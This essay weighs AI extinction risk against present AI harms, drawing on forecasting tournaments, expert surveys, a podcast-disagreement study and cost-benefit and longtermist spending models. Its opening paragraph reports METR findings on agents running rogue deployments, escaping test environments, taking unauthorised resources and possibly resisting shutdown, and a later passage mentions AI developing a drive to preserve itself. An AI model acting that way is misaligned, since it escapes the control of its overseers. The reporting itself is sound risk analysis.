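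METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would run outside the company's control. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes its conclusion that agents at the time could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR warned that this could change rapidly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. It also charts incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions, a category that includes breaking out of closed test environments and acquiring resources they were not meant to have.

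In early 2026, the answer to the part of the question about avoiding shutdown was still no, at least inside the companies. The incidents show that AI systems sometimes take resources without permission, but not that they can use them to sustain themselves in the wild. A positive answer before 2031 remains possible. The participants' forecasts imply that it would leave the median sceptic at about 1% and the median concerned participant still at about 25%.

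Those forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and the forecasters may have changed their minds since. Accuracy so far favours neither group. The sceptics came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which the median expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

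### Agreement about the longer run

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the human population falling by half, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would bring about at least one of them, and the median concerned participant 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median chance of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

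The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the 30% and 40% don't show how much each change narrowed the gap, or whether the groups disagreed only about timing. Another forecast helps a little. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%. Allowing for survivors therefore did little to bring the groups together, and most of the narrowing must have come from the longer period or the inclusion of low well-being.

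Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' dates reflected different assumptions about how the world changes. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this preference could result from the group's position, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent lacks support from the historical record and has to rely on theory. The study cannot show whether the concerned group would trust such arguments on other subjects.

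Some sceptics' comments also suggest that people's probability estimates are a poor guide to their priorities. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. These sceptics disagreed enormously with the concerned group about how likely catastrophe was, but they may have hardly disagreed about what to do.

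### Disagreement in podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the sources of disagreement using transcripts of 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Large language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each. Two models did every task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

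The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. Within each pair, the models separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root disagreement. A typical pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that extinction allows no second attempt. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether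 people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on two debates about harms closer to the present, one about jobs and the other about AI companions. The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each type, and the remainder are about definitions. The exception is the figure for values in the companionship debate, which the researchers describe as a share of all disagreements.

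| | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 7,526 | 869 | 265 |
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The speakers in the existential-risk debate spent much of their time on present facts that hardly anyone on the other side disputed. Present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements.

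The main question about jobs is whether new work will replace the old, as it has after earlier inventions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and the labour market will correct itself, and about what society owes people who lose out from a change that is good on average. That last disagreement is about values, so values can be an important part of a disagreement between two particular people even if they account for a small share of disagreement overall.

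Values seem to matter most in the debate about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a chatbot company, argues that AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measured benefits, but questions whether a relationship with a machine counts as the companionship lonely people are missing. Values made up a larger share of the disagreement than of the premises (33.4% against 25.6%), but with only 65 conclusions on the two sides, this difference could easily be chance. Only about a quarter of the opposed pairs contradicted each other at all, compared with 82% on existential risk.

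People may leave their values unstated, which would make disputes look more factual in transcripts than they are. The models did reconstruct unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises they recorded. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. These results make the problem less serious, but Koçak and colleagues accept that a person's argument may not even imply the values that motivate them. Podcast guests are also an odd sample of the people who disagree about AI.

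A larger problem for anyone interested in priorities is that neither study grouped people by them. Rosenberg and colleagues selected people for their different estimates of catastrophe, and Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time. A pessimist about extinction was therefore compared with an optimist such as LeCun, and never with someone who thinks AI is dangerous but wants discrimination dealt with first. Such a person might be a pessimist in all three debates, in which case they would never be paired with a pessimist about extinction.

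This selection would hide a conflict of values even if there were one. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so people who are asked only whether it will happen will rarely disagree about values. They might if they were asked how much fraud or discrimination to tolerate for a slightly lower chance of extinction. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their finding that disputes about AI risk are mostly not moral. But neither study asked anyone to choose between risks, so the support is weaker than it seems.

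### What recent surveys asked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wide range of AI risks. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

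If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest figure at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. Misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, was at about 17%. With practical and affordable safeguards, the figures for capabilities and for weapons both fell to 12% and misalignment to 9%, but no risk fell below 5%.

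These estimates are among the most current, but they don't measure the risk of extinction. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and the scale has no higher category for the death of everyone. The experts may also lean towards alarm. They had no tested forecasting record, many volunteered, and they rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse event, the death of 800 million people.

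The survey came closer to asking about priorities when it let every expert name the three risks that most concerned them.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the top choice received only about twice that. Most of these risks include both harms that are already happening and much larger ones to come, so the list doesn't divide into two camps. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, which suggests that people worry about risks for reasons other than expected damage. Experts who named a risk as a top concern were also not saying that the next dollar should go to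 it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 119%. Perhaps these respondents were thinking of catastrophes that could happen sooner than AGI, or thought that being concerned takes little effort.

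Field also found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. This fits the podcast study, where the central question about existential risk was whether AI's behaviour is designed or emerges. The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety, and Field suggests starting with better explanations. The adversarial collaboration gives reason to doubt that this would achieve much. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could repeat the arguments accurately, yet their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points.

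Some surveys have asked people outside the field whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The statement does not rank extinction above present harm, so the 70% is evidence that most voters took the risk seriously, but not that they would put it first. None of these surveys asked people to divide a fixed budget between extinction risk and present harm.

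### When a dispute about dates is about something else

The exchange between Etzioni and Bostrom's defenders also shows how people can treat a forecast as a claim about priority. To conclude from a survey about dates that the danger deserves little effort now, one must also assume that a distant danger can wait. Dafoe and Russell could accept everything in Etzioni's survey and still reject that assumption.

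Whether a distant danger can wait depends on how bad it is and whether early work helps. If superhuman AI is 40 years away and making it safe takes 30, the work has to begin within ten years. If it is only 15 years away, but nobody can do useful safety research until they know what the systems look like, effort today would be wasted. People who agree on every date can therefore still differ over importance and tractability, which is how Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange. Andrew Ng made a similar point about tractability in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, when he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet nobody had set foot on.

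The same ambiguity affects Field's statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". People can reject it because they think AGI is close, or because they think it is worth worrying about at any distance. The 42% who agreed may also have had different dates in mind, and different ideas of how much warning is enough. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner would change some of their minds, but not those of people who think early work is useless.

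People who work on today's AI systems have equally varied reasons. Prunkl and Whittlestone list three: advanced AI is far off or hard to predict, today's problems are as serious as any future ones, and people alive today should have priority. A good forecast could overturn the belief that advanced AI is far off, and better measurement of harm could test whether today's problems are as serious as future ones. Giving priority to people alive today is a value, so neither forecasts nor measurements would refute it. But it does not by itself put present harm first, because extinction in the coming decades would kill many of those people.

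## Comparing the risks when only people alive now count

About 8 billion people are alive today, and extinction would kill all of them. Someone who cares only about those people can compare extinction risk with present harm by counting lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A programme against present harm is a better use of the same money only if it saves more than 8,000 lives or does something equally good.

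### One programme, two probabilities

The calculation is a product of three numbers:

expected lives saved = people alive × probability of extinction × share of that risk removed

Suppose a safety programme would remove one thousandth of whatever extinction risk AI poses. The programme saves 9,600 lives in expectation if that risk is 0.12%, the sceptics' final median in the adversarial collaboration, and 1.6 million if it is 20%, the concerned group's median. A present-harm programme that costs the same and saves 50,000 lives therefore saves far more than the safety programme at the lower estimate, but far fewer at the higher one.

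Tractability matters just as much as probability. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% but thinks the programme would remove a sixth of it also gets an estimate of 1.6 million expected lives saved. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks the programme would remove only six millionths of it gets 9,600.

These calculations make the safety programme look slightly better than it should. Both estimates run to 2100, by which time most people now alive will have died of other causes. A catastrophe in 2090 would mainly kill people who haven't been born yet, whom this comparison doesn't count. Someone who thinks extinction will come within a decade, if it happens at all, can count nearly all of the 8 billion people alive now.

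### What a government would pay

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. They estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for smoke alarms or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. This value is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, and in the United States it is about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people.

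The probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

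Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 × 5/9) | about 0.055 points |
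| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, the lowest official figure they use | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefits is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future people are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

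AI plays a small part in this result. The listed items add up to about $320 billion, with roughly $300 billion for pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the package could pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

Assuming an AI disaster would kill everyone, cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1.17 trillion to Americans on the same cautious figures, so the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself with a cut of less than 0.001 points. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% comes to about 0.016% per decade, and the $10 billion would have to remove about 5% of that. The concerned group's 20% comes to nearly 3% per decade, and removing 0.03% of that risk would be enough. Removing 5% of the risk with $10 billion isn't an absurd hope, though a sceptic might doubt it.

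Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's benefits with its own costs, so passing this test does not put extinction risk first. A measure against AI fraud could also pass, perhaps by a wider margin.

### Does the longtermist argument overshoot?

Shulman and Thornley wanted to show that governments can justify this spending without longtermism. They object to longtermism's best-known argument, which holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They think it "overshoots", because a loss that great would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a minuscule cut in the risk. A government that acted on the argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove that government.

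They also think a democratic government would lose little by funding only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the best measures already pass and later ones reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other cuts it by only 0.25 more.

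Ord disagreed that longtermism requires too much sacrifice. He argued that valuing people equally regardless of when they live does not require vast sacrifices, any more than valuing them equally regardless of where they were born does. A moral theory can be impartial about time and still limit what a state may demand of its citizens. Many people would also find it especially bad to be the generation that ends a chain of 10,000 generations, which gives them a reason to do more than cost-benefit analysis supports without going to extremes. Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risk about a hundredfold from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term.

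The answer to Ord was that an official cannot use these milder arguments to work out how much risk each billion dollars must remove. That seems right, because a limit on sacrifice sets only a maximum, and a treasury also needs a threshold for funding one measure and rejecting another. Cost-benefit analysis supplies one, but only by reducing the value of future people to what present citizens would pay for their sake, which is a separate question. Ord's reply does succeed against the broader charge, since someone can care a great deal about the future without accepting the underground colonies.

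### How much of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a purely selfish society should spend on the problem. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly the extra chance of survival it buys. If s is the share of income spent, this condition becomes:

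s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of average consumption, so an American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years at $56,000 a year. For a cautious estimate, he sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be at least about 1.8% of GDP.

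The full model assumes that money can do much more to reduce the risk. Its baseline is a 1% risk ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
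| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

The share in the last row is lower because when money works very well, less of it is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2% and drew the other main assumptions from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the simulations.

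Society should spend nothing when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of income. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Replacing the baseline risk of 1% with the sceptics' 0.12% lowers it to 0.36, so a sceptic can accept everything else in the model and conclude that society should spend nothing.

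The baseline result has a problem, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, at the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even eliminating the entire removable half of the risk would be worth just $50,000. The cause appears to be that Jones values a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as a single year's sacrifice, which makes the benefit look ten times too large.

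When the units match, the product at the baseline is 0.3, so the best amount to spend in that case is zero. The simple estimate of 1.8% becomes about 0.18% of GDP a year over a decade, or some $56 billion a year for the United States. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably also much too high. In the abstract of the published version, Jones kept the broader conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

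Even $56 billion would be far more than current spending on catastrophic AI risk, which Shulman and Thornley put at less than $100 million a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but added that it was far more than anyone spends now. That weaker claim still holds after the correction if the cautious estimate of effectiveness is about right.

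Assumptions about the effectiveness of spending also explain most of the difference between the two calculations. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would remove 0.1 of 1.85 percentage points of risk, or about 5%. In Jones's baseline, the same money would remove less than 0.5%. Part of this tenfold gap may be justified, because most of Shulman and Thornley's package goes to pandemic defences, which are better understood than the control of advanced AI. But none of these economists or philosophers measured how much risk a dollar removes.

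### Doubts about the estimates

The probabilities are also matters of judgement. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists biases that could distort surveys of AI experts, such as overconfidence and the wording of the questions. Shulman and Thornley admit that machine learning researchers' answers in one survey changed by an implausible amount after minor rewording. Jones's result also depends on the range of risks he chose. When he let the risk go up to 10% in the simulations, the average best level of spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

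Doubt about the probabilities can be a reason to spend more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. Someone with this aversion considers a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. If the range runs from 0.12% to 20%, they will act much as if the risk were 20%. A sceptic could reply that this lets the most alarmed forecaster determine how much is spent.

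Lashkari also puts question marks beside Jones's effectiveness figure of 0.01. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) raised the more basic worry that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If they are right about a programme, its effectiveness is negative, and raising the risk by one in a million adds 8,000 expected deaths. A donor therefore has to know which safety work to fund as well as how much to give.

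Jones also values extinction as the sum of 8 billion separate deaths. In a published comment, *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tests this against US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million.

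One explanation is that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also considers whether the public is bad at judging tiny probabilities, and whether each country hopes others will pay. These two explanations seem more likely than the first, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do. Still, economists also derive the $10 million figure from people's behaviour, so they cannot simply dismiss behaviour that implies a lower one.

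### When the same standard favours speed

Counting only people alive now can also weaken the case for delaying AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the premise that without superintelligence, everyone alive now will die, after another 40 years on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this average to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the cut-off would be about 33%.

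The simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. When Bostrom adds the option to wait while safety improves, the best delay is often a few months or years, and longer if the danger is high and safety improves slowly. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only people alive now is the correct standard.

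The result counts against long delays, not against safety research. Research that makes a launch safer is worth even more if survivors can expect 1,400 years of life. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that survivors would live that long. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also ask what a typical individual would choose, and find that in some cases that person would rather not develop transformative AI at all.

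### Putting present harms on the same scale

Most of the present harms in this dispute are not fatal. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program loses income, and a person detained by police after a faulty facial match loses liberty. Comparing these losses with extinction requires a judgment about how much lost income or liberty is as bad as a death.

Governments sometimes set such rates. Shulman and Thornley describe how the US Department of Justice justified a 2010 rule on access for disabled people. Officials reasoned that the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who do not use wheelchairs were each willing to pay only pennies for the access of those who do. In 2012 the department supported a rule against prison rape with an estimate of what Americans would pay to prevent rape. Economists could use the same method for discrimination by software or for unwanted surveillance.

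Attempts to measure AI harms have mostly used severity levels instead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 recorded AI incidents from an MIT database. Malicious use accounts for 567 of them, discrimination and toxic content for 243, and socioeconomic and environmental harm for 24. The severity ratings run from 0 to 5, but they are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also compares categories of harm only by their order of severity. This sensibly avoids false precision, but nobody can add up ordinal ratings and divide the total by a programme's cost. The incident counts also don't measure how many people each incident hurt.

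Some scales rank deaths and financial losses together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Its examples for the second level are a plane crash and a $500 million scam. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues uses five levels to cover ten kinds of harm, including discrimination, civil rights, privacy and democratic norms. On that scale, a crash that kills 50 people is "substantial" and a $500 million scam is "severe", one level higher, whereas the first scale puts both on the same level.

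The survey counts either 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. At the American value of a statistical life, 1 million deaths would equal $10 trillion in losses, a hundred times the survey's figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They call for a separate study to agree on a scale, and until there is one, the survey can't be used to convert one kind of harm into another.

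The choice of measure can also change how much risk people will accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people might set different limits if they looked at quality of life instead of lives lost. A society might lose its privacy and free elections without any extra deaths.

Suppose that software wrongly refuses homes to 1 million people, and that a housing programme costing the same as the safety programme would prevent this. If each person would pay $5,000 to avoid the refusal, the housing programme is worth $5 billion, or 500 lives at $10 million each. That is far less than the 9,600 lives the safety programme saves if the risk is 0.12%. If each refusal is instead as bad as losing $100,000, the housing programme is worth 10,000 lives, slightly more than the safety programme. If the risk is 20%, the safety programme is worth more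 on either estimate of the harm.

Willingness to pay is a poor guide to which of those values is right, because people can't pay money they don't have. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States, in line with incomes. The same problem affects the housing example, where the applicants the software turns away may be the poorest, and $5,000 could be all they have.

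## What future generations and justice change

The comparison between the housing programme and the safety programme counted only people alive now. It also treated a loss as equally important whoever suffered it and whoever caused it. Many people reject one or both of these assumptions. If future generations count, preventing extinction could be worth thousands or even trillions of times more. If it matters who caused a harm, or who is worst off, preventing a smaller loss today could come first.

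### How future lives can dominate the comparison

The philosopher David Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* with two imaginary wars that Derek Parfit described in 1984. One kills 99% of humanity and the other kills everyone. If only the deaths count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it many times worse because humanity could recover from the first war, but the second would prevent all the lives that might have followed.

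*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Nick Bostrom's 2013 estimate of the number of future lives. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, a population of 1 billion might last another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the same reduction is worth about 80 lives.

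In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The "restricted" one, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion lives per century on Earth for a million years. The "low" one is 10¹⁸. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for a small chance that humans or conscious digital minds will spread through space.

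For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance over the next century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in a trillion for each $100. The table gives the lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

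| Spending on | Restricted estimate | Low estimate | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic defence | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |

Greaves and MacAskill compare these figures with that for malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They chose bed nets because few other interventions with good evidence do more for people now. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports their figures for AI.

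If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bed nets would save. Counting future lives therefore reverses the ranking here, even on the restricted estimate.

The reversal also depends on giving a life the same weight whenever it occurs. If a benefit lost 1% of its value for every year of delay, a life saved in 1,000 years would count for about 1/23,000 of a life saved today. An endless future with a steady population would then be worth about as much as 100 years at full weight. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and 38% of the specialists in one survey agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

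### If failing to create people wrongs nobody

Shulman and Thornley point out that many people don't accept that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. One reason is a *person-affecting* view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not badly off, so their absence wrongs nobody. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the related idea that adding happy people does not make the world better. He also cites David Benatar for the worry that our descendants might suffer, in which case a future without them might be no loss.

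A person-affecting view doesn't put present harm first, because extinction would still kill everyone alive, and the comparison is again the one in the previous section. *High risk, low reward* also lists several reasons to regret extinction that don't require counting unborn people: human projects would remain unfinished, every culture and family would end, and there would be no more art or science. These losses are serious, but nobody can multiply them by 10²⁴ to get an astronomical total.

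Greaves and MacAskill instead reply that an AI catastrophe need not involve extinction. An authoritarian leader might use superintelligent AI to conquer the world, then hand power to a system with the same ideology. Many people or digital minds would live under that system for as long as civilisation lasted. Preventing this would improve the lives of a large future population without changing how many people there are, so it can be valuable even if creating extra people is not.

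This reply helps the case for reducing existential risk more than the case for reducing extinction risk. Someone persuaded by it might prioritize preventing permanent dictatorship over preventing extinction, and might share many of the present-harm side's worries about surveillance and concentrated power.

Person-affecting views also have trouble with policies that change who is born. Over a century, a dictatorship and a free society would come to contain different people. Nobody born under the dictatorship would be worse off because of it, since they would otherwise not have existed. A "narrow" person-affecting view therefore does not count the dictatorship as worse, which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible. They add that "wide" views, which pair off members of the two populations and compare how well the two people in each pair live, would tend to count the dictatorship as worse.

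They draw a parallel with climate policy. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any policy will affect who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. That is a good argument against ignoring the welfare of future people. It doesn't show that a world with more people is better, and a case against extinction based on the number of future lives depends on that claim.

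### What one safer century adds

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that extra happy lives make the world better. His objection is that longtermists overstate how many of those lives a reduction in risk would save. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same extinction risk, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

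v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r) ÷ r. Those add up to v ÷ r, so the cut is worth:

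(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only one century's worth of value.

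A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the lasting risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. But when only living people count, removing a given fraction of the risk saves more lives when the risk is higher. A forecast of high risk therefore strengthens the argument from living people, but doesn't by itself strengthen the argument from future generations.

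Under the model, with 10 billion lives per century and a lasting risk of 20%, Greaves and MacAskill's $100 for AI safety saves 0.05 lives instead of 100. With a lasting risk of 1%, it saves one life. Even 0.05 is twice the figure for bed nets, so the ranking doesn't change, but it now depends on whether $1 billion would remove 1% of the danger. If it removed half as much, the two would tie at the 20% risk.

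More optimistic assumptions raise the value, though often by less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. If value doesn't grow but the cut applies to this century and every future one, it is worth about 0.56v.

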